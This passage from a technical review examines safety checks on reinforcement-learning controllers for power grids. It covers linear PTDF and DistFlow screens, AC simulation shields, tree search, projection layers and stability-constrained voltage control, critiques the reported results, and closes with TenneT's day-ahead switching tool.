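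There is no such error study for the first stage's voltage test, which cannot be done with PTDFs. The Jacobian could supply the voltage sensitivities the test needs, but Shamseldein gives no formula for them. He acknowledges that the two stages do not protect against voltage collapse.

The evidence is weakest for line outages. Shamseldein tripped each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines in turn, and the AC solver converged in only one case. He attributes the failures to the solver and to the test grid, which is known to be ill-conditioned. He may be right, but a failed solution can also mean that the grid has no steady state after the outage, and he mentions trajectories towards voltage collapse. He writes that the error "remains bounded" after a line trip if the program recomputes the PTDFs and the grid stays away from collapse. The 19 failed cases cannot support this claim because there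 are no AC flows to compare with.

The AC solver did converge for all 20 generator trips he tested, and the rejection rate stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 per cent. But these cases are an easier test of the PTDFs, because losing a generator does not change how the lines connect.

### Rejection rates outside the main test

The low rejection rate does not carry over to other conditions or to other networks trained in a similar way.

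| Network and conditions | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| Early version with absolute targets | 100% |
| Selected network, main test | 0.78% |
| Inertia constant of 5.2 seconds (original grid) | 99.9% |
| Inertia constant of 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Inertia constant of 3.1 seconds | 1.6% |
| Inertia constant of 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |
| Five networks retrained on 10 to 100 per cent of the data | 0 to 16.4% |
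| Another retrained network, with time steps of 0.05 to 1 second | 95 to 100% |

Shamseldein attributes the rejections on the original grid to training on the low-inertia version. This explanation is incomplete, because he also varied the inertia constant between 3 and 8 seconds in the training data. The two settings at which the stages rejected almost everything are within that range, and the stages rejected far less at 2.1 seconds, which is outside it. More inertia should also make a given change in power less likely to break a limit on how fast the frequency changes. The results do not show which stage rejected the proposals, so the cause is unclear. Rejections also rose sharply when he reduced demand to 80 or 90 per cent of normal, although the training data included demand at 90 per cent.

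Retraining can affect the rejection rate as much as operating conditions do. A network retrained on the full data set had 14 per cent of its proposals rejected, compared with 0.78 per cent for the network in the main test. Shamseldein attributes the difference to chance in training. If so, the 0.78 per cent rate applies to one selected network, and an operator who retrained the controller could not assume that the new one would have a similar rate.

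He takes the high rejection rates as evidence that the safeguards work, because frequency remained normal throughout. But when the stages reject 99.9 per cent of proposals, the conventional controller is running the grid, and it was already known to be able to run this simulation. The result does not show whether the rejected actions were dangerous, and the study does not report how many of them an AC simulation would have found safe.

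### The untested fallback

Shamseldein's algorithm sends the conventional controller's action to the generators without passing it through either stage. He argues that falling back on this controller limits the worst case to what the industry already accepts. But automatic generation control responds to the area control error, which does not include line loading. If the PTDF screen rejects a proposal because it would overload a line, the replacement may overload the same line.

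The industry's experience with conventional control comes from grids that conventional control has been running. Here the learned controller may have spent several minutes shifting generation before the check first rejects an action. The conventional controller then takes over in a state it might never have reached itself, perhaps with several lines near their limits or generators with little room to adjust their output. Tabas and Zhang's filter avoids this problem within its linear model by keeping the grid in states that its own conventional controller can handle. Shamseldein's stages test each action but don't check whether the fallback would still be safe afterwards.

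Testing the fallback with a second PTDF screen would add only 2 milliseconds. The designer would still have to decide what to do if both actions failed the screen.

The fallback, conventional control, may also damp oscillations better than the learned controller. Shamseldein reports a damping ratio of 0.0051 under conventional control and 0.0019 under the learned controller for the main oscillation between regions. A lower ratio means the swings die out more slowly. He considers the difference negligible because the simulation constrains frequency so tightly, but acknowledges that neither stage would detect a poorly damped oscillation.

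### One-step simulation as a check on switching

A program can avoid the errors of a DC model by simulating the proposed action before executing it. It applies the action to a copy of the grid model, solves the AC power flow for the next time step, and compares the resulting line loadings with their limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests such a check in Grid2Op.

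Malik compares a flat policy, which is a single neural network, with a two-level design in which a high-level network proposes an action and a low-level program executes it. He trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid. For the stress tests, he forced a line out of service and let each controller run for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. He also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them.

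| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading ratio | Average actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, forced outage | Flat, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus grid, forced outage | Flat, with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus grid, forced outage | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
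| Large grid | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time. But the average peak loading ratio was still 1.14, so lines were overloaded even though the shield tested every proposal by AC simulation. This result contradicts Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant, independent of policy quality".

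The shield can fail in this way because doing nothing can also be unsafe. Malik's appendix says the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, which leaves any existing overload in place. The main text describes a different rule, in which the shield looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. Neither rule covers cases where no available action is safe.

Looking only one step ahead may be a second cause. According to the appendix, the controller can only open a single line or do nothing. It cannot close a line, split a substation or change a generator's output. Suppose it opens a line and the simulation predicts a highest loading ratio of 0.97, so the shield accepts the action. If demand then rises by 5 per cent, the ratio reaches about 1.02, and the controller cannot close the line again. The two-level controller's average peak was 0.85 in the same test, which suggests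 that the outages did not usually cause overloads by themselves and that the flat policy's accepted actions made matters worse. Malik names delayed overloads as a reason to simulate several steps in future work.

The large grid is a poor test of the shield, because the flat policy survived all 200 steps without one and had a lower peak loading than the shield-only version. Adding the shield to the two-level controller reduced its peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but both values are within the limit. Malik does not include a controller that always does nothing. With so few useful actions available, such a controller might have survived just as long, and the shield would rarely have blocked it.

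The preprint is also unfinished and still contains an instruction to replace two figures with charts from a draft. It gives the shield's limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and describes the large grid as having both 59 lines and 118 buses. One section describes the shield-only version as a trained flat policy, but the appendix describes it as a source of random actions. Until Malik resolves these differences, the results are more useful for illustrating how a shield fails than for measuring how well one works.

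### Comparing a proposal with the alternatives

A shield with a fixed limit can block an action that would reduce an overload. In the earlier three-bus example, line 1–3 carries 116.7 MW against a limit of 110 MW. Suppose a controller proposes moving 10 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, which would lower the flow to 113.3 MW. The shield rejects this because the line would still be overloaded, and doing nothing leaves the flow at 116.7 MW.

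One remedy is to predict the result of the fallback $a_0$ as well, and accept a proposal $a$ if

$$\max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell(s,a)\le\max\left(1-m,\ \max_\ell\hat\rho_\ell(s,a_0)\right)$$

The proposal now passes because its predicted ratio is 1.03, compared with 1.06 for doing nothing. But the rule compares only the most heavily loaded line, so it would also accept an action that removed an overload of 1.06 on one line and created overloads of 1.05 on two others. A designer could prevent this by also comparing the number or the total size of the overloads.

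Rolander, Weiss and colleagues, in *Combined use of grid reconfiguration and redispatch in congested power systems*, use a comparison like this instead of a veto. A learned controller proposes a new arrangement for one substation, and an optimisation program based on the AC equations calculates a redispatch. Their adaptive method then simulates four options: the switching action alone, the redispatch alone, both together, and no action. It carries out whichever gives the lowest maximum loading, so doing nothing is tested like the other options rather than used as a default.

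The simulations covered 100 months on a 14-bus grid and used three separately trained controllers. The controllers acted only when a line exceeded 95 per cent of its limit. When the redispatch program also aimed for 95 per cent, fewer runs ended early with the adaptive method than with the learned controller alone. The adaptive method also did better than a simpler method that always adds redispatch if a line remains overloaded after switching. With a target of 94 per cent, one run ended early with the adaptive method and two with the simpler method.

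A margin of one percentage point made this much difference partly because the simulations rely on an imperfect forecast of the next five minutes. A redispatch that aims for exactly 95 per cent can leave a line slightly above it, which activates the learned controller again and can disrupt its planned sequence of actions. AC simulation avoids the DC model's errors but not the forecast's, so it also needs a margin.

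Redispatch alone, with the 94 per cent target, completed every run. Adding switching cut the average cost to about a tenth. These results suggest that learned switching saves money, but that redispatch is the more dependable way to keep this small grid running. Rolander and colleagues do not report how often the program chose each option, so it is unclear how many of the learned controller's proposals were worse than doing nothing.

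### Simulating several steps ahead

An action that looks best over one step can cause problems later. To account for this, Meppelink, Rajaei and Cremer (2025), in *A hybrid curriculum learning and tree search approach for network topology control*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. They use a neural network to guide which actions the search tries first. The program then executes the first action of the sequence that keeps the grid running longest with low line loading.

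They tested it on a 118-bus grid with 100 possible substation actions, using 52 simulated weeks in which an opponent disconnected lines. The search ran for up to 150 iterations whenever a line exceeded 98 per cent of its limit. It kept the grid running 30 per cent longer than a controller trained by reinforcement learning did. That controller simulated its 25 highest-ranked actions one step ahead and chose the best.

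Most of this gain may come from testing more actions. A third method used no neural network and simulated all 100 actions one step ahead. Tree search kept the grid running only 5 per cent longer than this method. The reported percentages imply that simulating all 100 actions kept the grid running about 24 per cent longer than simulating the learned controller's best 25. A learned controller can therefore leave out useful actions before any check is run, and a shield that only accepts or rejects its proposals will not recover them.

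The network refined by reinforcement learning survived 35 per cent longer than its predecessor when each used one-step simulation, but the predecessor did better when each guided the tree search. Meppelink and colleagues explain that the older network is more confident in a few actions, so the search follows them further ahead, while the refined network spreads the same number of simulations over more alternatives. A controller's performance behind one kind of check therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance behind another.

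Tree search takes a lot of computation, although an operator can stop it at any time and use the best action found so far. Meppelink and colleagues wanted to favour actions that are electrically close to the overloaded line. PTDFs would be a natural measure of this distance, but the grid's connections differ in each branch of the tree, and they considered recomputing the factors for each one too slow. Instead, they counted the lines between the action and the overload. Most of the effective actions were within four lines of the overload, and favouring those gave 15 per cent longer survival over three rounds of training. They suggest bus split distribution factors as a better measure for future work.

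### Penalties instead of a check

Some designers try to make the controller itself avoid violations, so that no program has to block its actions. A common method gives each violation a cost and trains the controller to maximise

$$J-\lambda\,(C-\tau)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $C$ is the expected total cost of violations, $\tau$ is the permitted cost, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that rises while the controller exceeds it. The limit applies to an average over many runs, so even a controller that meets it can overload a line in a particular state.

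Marchesini and colleagues tested this method in RL2Grid with two sets of constraints. One set allowed no islanding or loss of supply, and the other limited how often lines became overloaded or disconnected. They trained the controllers on the 14-bus grid with 50 possible switching actions, the easiest of their switching tasks. The constrained controllers kept the grid running for less time and had more severe overloads than controllers trained without constraints. They also still often exceeded the limits. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn, so the controllers became worse at every part of it.

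*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with advice from a language model. Its learning algorithm, Safety-SAC, trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future overloads and voltage violations. Every 200 training steps, a program selects stored examples where the controller earned a low reward. It describes the grid state and the poor action to the language model, which suggests different busbar connections. Grid2Op then simulates the suggestion from the same state, and the program stores the result beside the original example for further training.

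This simulation checks the training data, so the controller learns from the simulated outcome of a suggestion and not from the language model's prediction of that outcome. Neither the language model nor the simulator tests the trained controller's actions before execution.

On a 118-bus grid, the full design survived 357 steps on average, or 30 hours of a possible week. The same learning algorithm without the language model or the safety network survived 92 steps. With the full design, lines were overloaded in 0.42 per cent of steps, and voltages were outside their limits in 1.73 per cent. These percentages exclude steps after a collapse, so a controller can have a low violation rate and still black out the grid early. On a 36-bus grid, the controller with the lowest overload rate was trained with a simple rule that simulates a few plausible corrections one step ahead. It had overloads in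 0.45 per cent of steps, compared with 0.82 per cent for the full design, but survived half as long. The full design's survival figure on that grid, 1,028 steps, needs an explanation because it exceeds the stated test length of 864 steps.

It is also doubtful that the safety penalty did anything. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\max(0,\ Q_c-\epsilon_c)$$

where $Q_c$ is the predicted cost and $\epsilon_c$ is the tolerated level. They keep $Q_c$ between 0 and 1 and set $\epsilon_c$ to 1, so the expression is always zero. If the program used these settings, the safety network could influence the controller only through the layers it shares with the reward network. The improvement would then have to come mainly from the language model's suggestions, the shared layers or chance. The settings may be a misprint, but nobody can attribute the results to the penalty until the researchers clarify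 this.

### Linear factors that guide exploration

*RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model during training to decide which actions a controller should try. A new controller usually explores by choosing actions at random, but random switching on a power grid soon causes a blackout, which ends the run before the controller has encountered much of the grid's behaviour.

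The program finds the most heavily loaded line and uses LODFs to predict the effect of opening each other line. It keeps the openings that should relieve the loaded line without overloading another, and the controller explores by choosing among these. Grid2Op then calculates the AC result, and the controller learns from that.

The study compared controllers on a 36-bus grid after 20 hours of training with either random or guided exploration. A run could last at most 8,062 steps, and taking no action kept the grid running for 4,734 steps on average.

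| Penalty on switching during training | Steps survived, random exploration | Steps survived, guided exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,929 | 6,657 |
| 1 | 5,327 | 6,604 |
| 1.5 | 4,916 | 6,761 |

With the largest penalty, the controller that explored at random learned to do nothing in 93 per cent of steps and barely outlasted one that never acted. The guided controller had used the linear factors to find switching actions that were worth their penalty, so it did nothing in only 47 per cent of steps and survived 38 per cent longer.

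Errors in the factors matter less here than in a shield. If an LODF wrongly predicts that opening a line is safe, the simulated grid overloads and the controller learns to avoid that action. If it wrongly predicts harm, the controller may miss a useful option. Neither error affects a real grid during training. However, the finished controller acts without a check, and Dwivedi and colleagues do not use the factors to block its actions. Adding such a check would be easy because the program already calculates LODFs, but an AC simulation would be a safer final test.

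### Checks, rejections and fallbacks compared

None of these studies runs the same controller behind both a linear check and an AC check, so they cannot show how many more violations the linear check would let through. An experiment to measure this would have to record both checks' results for every proposed action, including rejected ones, and simulate the proposed action and the fallback from the same state. A dash in the table means that the design does not reject actions during operation.

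| Study | Check model | Action type | Rejection rate | Violations or survival | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamseldein, main test | PTDFs, then a one-machine frequency model | Redispatch | 0.78%, none by PTDFs according to the results table | No counts of overloads or voltage violations | Automatic generation control, untested |
| Shamseldein, original inertia | Same | Redispatch | 99.9% | No counts of overloads or voltage violations | Same |
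| Malik, flat policy after an outage | One-step AC simulation | Opening one line | About 15% of steps | Average peak loading ratio of 1.14 | Doing nothing or the nearest safe action, depending on the description |
| Malik, two-level policy after an outage | One-step AC simulation | Opening one line | About 0.1% of steps | Average peak loading ratio of 0.85 | Same |
| Rolander and colleagues, adaptive method | One-step AC simulation of four options | Substation switching and redispatch | No fixed limit; lowest loading wins | One run ended early with the 94% target | Doing nothing, simulated with the other options |
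| Meppelink and colleagues | AC simulation of action sequences | Substation switching | No fixed limit; longest survival wins | Survival 5% longer than with one-step tests of all actions | Best action found when the search stops |
| Marchesini and colleagues, constrained | None in operation; penalties in training | Switching | – | More severe overloads than without constraints | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 118 buses | None in operation; simulation of suggested actions in training | Substation switching | – | Overloads in 0.42% of steps, voltage violations in 1.73% | None |
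| Dwivedi and colleagues, no switching penalty | None in operation; LODFs guide exploration in training | Line switching | – | Survival for 83% of the longest possible run | None |

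## Linear checks on voltage control in distribution grids

The DC approximation is of little use on a distribution feeder, the network of lines that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Most feeders are radial: they branch like a tree and have no loops. Power balance alone then determines the flow on every line, apart from losses, so every PTDF is 0, 1 or −1. Voltage is often the first limit a feeder reaches, and the DC model leaves out both voltage and the line resistance that affects it. Where resistance is as large as reactance, active power shifts the voltage as much as reactive power does. Learned controllers on feeders set the output of solar inverters and batteries or switch capacitors, which supply reactive power in fixed blocks. Checking these actions requires a linear model of voltage.

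### The linearised DistFlow model

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, start from the DistFlow equations, a form of the AC power flow for radial feeders. Let a line with resistance $r_{ij}$ and reactance $x_{ij}$ run from bus $i$ to bus $j$, with $i$ nearer the substation. $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ are the active and reactive power entering the line at $i$, and $I_{ij}$ is its current. $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the injections at bus $j$, negative for a load, and $v_j=V_j^2$ is the squared voltage. Then

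$$P_{ij}=\sum_k P_{jk}-p_j+r_{ij}I_{ij}^2,\qquad Q_{ij}=\sum_k Q_{jk}-q_j+x_{ij}I_{ij}^2$$

$$v_i-v_j=2\,x_{ij}Q_{ij}+2\,r_{ij}P_{ij}-I_{ij}^2\,(x_{ij}^2+r_{ij}^2)$$

with $I_{ij}^2=(P_{ij}^2+Q_{ij}^2)/v_i$. The sums run over the lines leaving $j$ away from the substation. The first two equations balance power at bus $j$, and the third follows from Ohm's law after squaring the voltages.

The linear model drops every term that contains $I_{ij}^2$. It therefore ignores losses and a small correction to the voltage drop, but keeps resistance and reactive power. Adding up the drops from the substation outwards gives

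$$\mathbf{v}=v_0\mathbf{1}+\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{q}$$

where $v_0$ is the squared substation voltage. To find entry $(i,j)$ of $\mathbf{R}$, trace the paths from the substation to buses $i$ and $j$, add up the resistances of the lines they share, and double the sum. $\mathbf{X}$ does the same with reactances. If two buses share no line, an injection at one has no effect on the other's voltage in this model.

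The error always has the same sign if the line data and injections are correct and the lines have negligible capacitance. Let $L_P$ and $L_Q$ be the active and reactive losses on line $ij$ and everything beyond it. The true drop in squared voltage along the line exceeds the linear drop by

$$2\,(r_{ij}L_P+x_{ij}L_Q)-(r_{ij}^2+x_{ij}^2)\,I_{ij}^2$$

Since $L_P$ is at least $r_{ij}I_{ij}^2$ and $L_Q$ is at least $x_{ij}I_{ij}^2$, this is never negative, so the linear model never understates a voltage. Under these conditions, a check against the upper voltage limit cannot accept an action that violates that limit, but a check against the lower limit can.

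### A two-bus feeder

One line with $r=x=0.08$ per unit joins a substation at nominal voltage to a second bus. With a base of 1 MVA, powers in MW and Mvar are also per-unit values. The linear model gives $a=1+0.16\,(p+q)$ for the squared voltage at the second bus. The AC equations reduce to a quadratic with the solution

$$v=\frac{a+\sqrt{a^2-4\,(r^2+x^2)(p^2+q^2)}}{2}$$

Suppose the voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05.

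| Power at the second bus | Linear voltage | AC voltage | Result of a linear check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.5 MW and 0.1 Mvar | 0.951 | 0.949 | False acceptance |
| Solar export of 0.65 MW | 1.051 | 1.048 | False rejection |
| Solar export of 1 MW | 1.077 | 1.072 | Correct rejection |

The errors are below 0.01 per unit, but the permitted band is only 0.1 wide.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

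Inverter settings are continuous, so a program can adjust an unsafe proposal instead of rejecting it. A safety layer finds the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal $\hat u$. For inverters, the action $u$ lists the active and reactive output of each one, and the problem is

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\,\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2$$

subject to

$$0.95^2+e\ \le\ (v_0\mathbf{1}+\mathbf{R}\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{X}\mathbf{q})_j\ \le\ 1.05^2-e\quad\text{at every bus }j$$

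$$0\le p_i\le p_i^{\mathrm{av}},\qquad p_i^2+q_i^2\le s_i^2\quad\text{for every inverter }i$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ also include the loads, which the controller cannot change. The solar power available to inverter $i$ is $p_i^{\mathrm{av}}$, the inverter's rating is $s_i$, and $e$ is an allowance for model error. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the single best answer if one exists. The program needs a fallback for cases where no action meets all the limits, for example when heavy load pulls the voltage too low for the inverters to correct.

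Suppose the controller of a 1.1 MVA inverter on the two-bus feeder proposes exporting 1 MW with no reactive power. With $e=0$, the upper limit requires $p+q\le0.64$. The nearest action that meets this limit exports 0.82 MW and absorbs 0.18 Mvar. The linear model gives a resulting voltage of exactly 1.05, while the AC value is 1.046.

This action is the closest to the proposal, but exporting the full 1 MW while absorbing 0.36 Mvar also meets the limits and wastes no solar energy. A safety layer added after training does not select this second action because it minimises the distance from the proposal rather than the wasted energy.

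### Projection inside training

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, make the projection the last layer of the neural network. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final cost, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Because the projection is part of the network, this calculation uses the corrected action. The program obtains the derivatives from the conditions that hold at the optimum of the projection problem.

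In the two-bus example, the projection cancels any change to the proposal at right angles to the line $p+q=0.64$ and keeps any change along it. Training the network to waste less energy therefore pushes it towards exporting more power and absorbing more reactive power, until it finds the better action.

The same property is a problem when the best action lies well inside the limits. The derivatives cannot move an unsafe proposal inwards, so the corrected action stays on the boundary. Chen and colleagues penalize the distance between the proposal and its projection, which moves proposals back inside the limits.

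They tested the method on a 37-bus feeder with 21 solar installations, using a week of load and sunlight data at one-second intervals. The linear model set the limits, and an AC power flow calculated the actual voltages. The baseline was Volt/Var control, a standard rule that sets each inverter's reactive power from its own voltage. Voltages were outside the limits 22.3 per cent of the time under Volt/Var and never under the projected network, even before it had learned anything. After a day, the network wasted about as little solar energy as the best solution of the linear model. An AC optimisation wasted less because it could let the voltage rise to the limit.

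On a laptop, the network took 4.5 milliseconds and the projection took 8.6 milliseconds. The AC optimisation took 1.02 seconds, longer than the one-second control interval, but it was searching for the best action. Checking the projected action would require solving only one AC power flow, which is a much smaller task.

The comparison with Volt/Var partly reflects the projected network's ability to reduce solar output, which Volt/Var lacks. The test also suited the linear model, because low voltage was not a concern and linearising around nominal voltage tends to overstate high voltages on a radial feeder. Chen and colleagues tightened the limits by a bound on the model's error, but the test does not show whether this margin would prevent low voltages.

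The evidence that training through the projection helps comes from a separate experiment on heating a building. The controller trained this way used on average 8 per cent less heat than one that applied the projection but ignored it in training. Each average covered a few training runs whose results varied by about 6 per cent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### A safety layer with a learned voltage model

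A safety layer can also use a learned model in place of DistFlow. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network on the results of random actions to predict every bus voltage one step ahead. If a predicted voltage breaks a limit, the safety layer linearises the neural network around the proposed action and solves a projection problem to find the smallest correction. This method needs no line data, but its predictions have no proven error bound, and the linearisation becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

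The tests used simulated grids of 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 solar inverters respectively. Each inverter had its own learned controller, which set only reactive power. The performance measure was the share of time steps in which every bus stayed within 5 per cent of nominal voltage. On every grid and in every month, this share was higher with the safety layer than with any of the three baselines, the multi-agent learning algorithms MADDPG, MATD3 and IDDPG. With the safety layer, it was about 95 per cent in almost every month on the 33-bus grid. On the 322-bus grid, it was about 80 per cent even from May to August, when the baselines did much worse.

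Even so, at least one voltage was outside the limits about a fifth of the time in the hardest months. The results do not separate errors in the learned model from cases where the inverters had too little reactive power to correct the voltage. The published projection problem omits the inverters' limits, so its answer may require more reactive power than an inverter can supply. The main text gives no computing time.

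Because the safety layer needs measurements from the whole grid, Yufeng Shi and colleagues also trained controllers to imitate its corrections using only measurements from each controller's own area. On the two smaller grids, these controllers could outperform the safety layer, but on the largest they did not match it.

### Policies with a stability proof

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) notes that most distribution networks lack real-time communication, which rules out a projection that coordinates all the inverters. If each inverter instead reacts to its own voltage, the inverters can overcorrect together and make the voltage swing. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, prevent this by restricting the functions that the neural networks can represent. Their proof assumes that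 the inverters adjust continuously. Feng and colleagues extend it to inverters that adjust at intervals of $\Delta T$:

$$q_i(t+1)=q_i(t)-\Delta T\,g_i(v_i(t))$$

The learned function $g_i$ is zero while the voltage is within limits and increases with voltage outside them. High voltage thus makes the inverter absorb more reactive power, and the response grows with the deviation. In the linear model, the voltages follow

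$$\mathbf{v}(t+1)=\mathbf{v}(t)-\Delta T\,\mathbf{X}\,g(\mathbf{v}(t))$$

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. Here it is $\Delta T^2\,g^\top\mathbf{X}\,g$, which is zero only when every inverter has stopped adjusting. It keeps falling if the diagonal matrix $\mathbf{G}$ of the slopes of the $g_i$ satisfies

$$0\prec\mathbf{G}\prec\frac{2}{\Delta T}\,\mathbf{X}^{-1}$$

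where $\prec$ means that the difference between the two sides is a positive definite matrix. The lower bound makes each inverter push the voltage in the right direction, and the upper bound stops it from pushing too hard. On the two-bus feeder, $\mathbf{X}$ is 0.16. If the response is proportional to the deviation and has no dead band, each step multiplies the deviation by $1-0.16k\,\Delta T$, where $k$ is the slope. With one-second steps, a slope of 5 leaves a fifth of the deviation, while a slope above 12.5 produces a growing oscillation.

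The lower bound requires no line data, because $\mathbf{X}$ is positive definite on any radial feeder whose lines have positive reactance. A neural network whose weights allow only increasing functions always meets it. The upper bound depends on $\mathbf{X}$, but it is easy to meet if the inverters adjust often. On Feng and colleagues' 13-bus feeder, it holds if they adjust more than 0.82 times a second.

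They compared this network with an optimised linear rule and with a controller trained without the restriction using DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each test used nonlinear simulations of 500 scenarios with voltages 5 to 15 per cent away from nominal. The table gives the average number of one-second steps needed to bring the controlled buses within 5 per cent of nominal.

| Feeder | Linear rule | Restricted network | DDPG, successful runs only | Scenarios in which DDPG failed |
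|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | About 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 | About 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | About 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 57% |

The restricted network succeeded in every scenario. DDPG was faster when it succeeded, but the comparison favours DDPG because it excludes the scenarios where it failed. On the single-phase 13-bus feeder, the restricted network took 0.37 milliseconds per action. A controller that optimised 30 steps ahead with the linear model and perfect line data took 450 milliseconds and restored the voltages about as quickly.

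These results concern recovery, whereas a safety layer is meant to keep each action within the limits. A controller can satisfy the stability theorem and still leave voltages outside the limits for half a minute, because the theorem doesn't limit how long recovery takes. The proof covers only buses with controllers, treats load and sunlight as constant during recovery, and assumes unlimited reactive power. A real inverter that reaches its limit can no longer respond as the proof requires. The proof also uses the linear model, so the evidence for the nonlinear grid comes from the 2,000 simulated scenarios.

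*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes the restriction on the neural network for grids with some communication, requiring the inverters' responses to be monotone collectively instead of one by one. An inverter can then respond to a neighbour's voltage as well as its own, using whatever communication links exist. The method still builds the stability condition into the neural networks.

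### How the linear voltage model fails

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, list projections, safety layers and Lyapunov methods among those that guarantee hard limits, but add that the guarantee can fail in deployment if the model differs from the real grid. Projections are especially vulnerable to such differences because, whenever a voltage limit forces a correction, they move the action exactly to the edge of the model's safe region. If $e=0$ and the model's errors are equally likely to go either way, about half of these corrected actions will break the real limit, however small the errors are.

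Even on the two-bus feeder, the linear model can produce an unsafe error under heavy reverse flow, when solar output exceeds local demand and power flows back to the substation. The earlier projection calculated the voltage from nominal conditions, which overstated it. Suppose the program instead starts from the measured voltage of 1.072 at 1 MW of export and uses the linear model only to predict the change. It chooses to export 0.855 MW and absorb 0.145 Mvar, for a predicted voltage of 1.05. The AC voltage is 1.051, so the error is smaller than before but now on the unsafe side. At 1 MW of export, losses have already weakened the effect of active power on voltage, so the linear model overstates by 15 per cent how much reducing output lowers the voltage.

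Unbalanced phases can produce larger errors. Many houses connect to only one of a feeder's three phases, but a single-phase model spreads their power evenly over all three. If such a model predicts a voltage rise of 2 per cent but all the solar panels are on one phase, that phase's voltage rises by about 6 per cent, ignoring the coupling between phases. Chen and colleagues tested a balanced single-phase version of their feeder, so their finding of no violations does not cover unbalanced phases. The linear DistFlow model has a three-phase version, but it assumes that the three voltages at each bus are nearly equal in size and evenly spaced in angle.

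Line data are often uncertain too. Yuanyuan Shi and colleagues note that equipment ageing, temperature and humidity change a feeder's parameters over time. If the two-bus line's true resistance is 25 per cent above its recorded value, the projected action of 0.82 MW and 0.18 Mvar absorbed, which was safe when the recorded value was correct, gives an AC voltage of 1.061. The resistance error outweighs the linear model's usual overstatement of voltage.

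Voltage regulators, like tap changers, move the voltage in steps, commonly of 0.625 per cent, but the linear model treats the substation voltage as fixed. If a regulator there steps up just after the program approves the same projected action, the AC voltage rises from 1.046 to 1.052, again with the correct resistance. A projection cannot easily control the regulator, because tap positions and the number of capacitor blocks in use are whole numbers, which makes the problem non-convex. The program would have to solve a harder mixed-integer problem, or set these devices separately and update $v_0$ after each step.

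Reconfiguring a feeder changes which lines its buses share, and therefore the entries of $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{X}$. If operators move an inverter's section of line to a different substation, the inverter no longer affects voltages on the old feeder, but a projection with the old matrices may still use it to lower them. The stability condition is less sensitive to this change because it holds for any radial layout, provided the inverters adjust often enough for the new $\mathbf{X}$. Operators sometimes close one switch before opening another, which briefly creates a loop that the condition does not cover. The program can recalculate both matrices quickly once it has the new switch positions, but on a feeder with few sensors it may not detect the change in time.

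## What grid operators and regulators do

Transmission operators use fast linear models to search for useful switching actions. But the tools they describe publicly are mostly optimisation programs, not learned controllers, and they recommend plans without carrying them out. Before a plan is carried out, operators normally run an AC calculation and a person decides whether to use the plan. One French system is an exception because it adjusts generation automatically, though it also calculates its orders by optimisation.

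### Day-ahead switching plans at TenneT

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, checks each evening whether the next day's grid will be secure. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that suggests switching plans for this check. The program's first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, with nine controllable substations.

The program calculates DC flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step, both with all elements in service and after each outage. A permitted arrangement has at most three open busbar couplers, and no single outage may create an island. The program selects arrangements that stay within limits for many hours and combines them into schedules for the day. It then narrows these to 20 or 30 and runs AC calculations on them, including outages, in the simulator that TenneT uses in operation. Operators compare the results on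 a dashboard and choose a schedule.

TenneT simplified this process when it first deployed the tool, because the full search took too long and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every day. The deployed version uses a fixed shortlist, which staff might update once a month after analysing past days and discussing new plans with operators. Each day, the program runs only the AC calculations for the shortlisted plans.

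Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They leave a systematic analysis of many congested days to a later article, so this figure is based on early experience.

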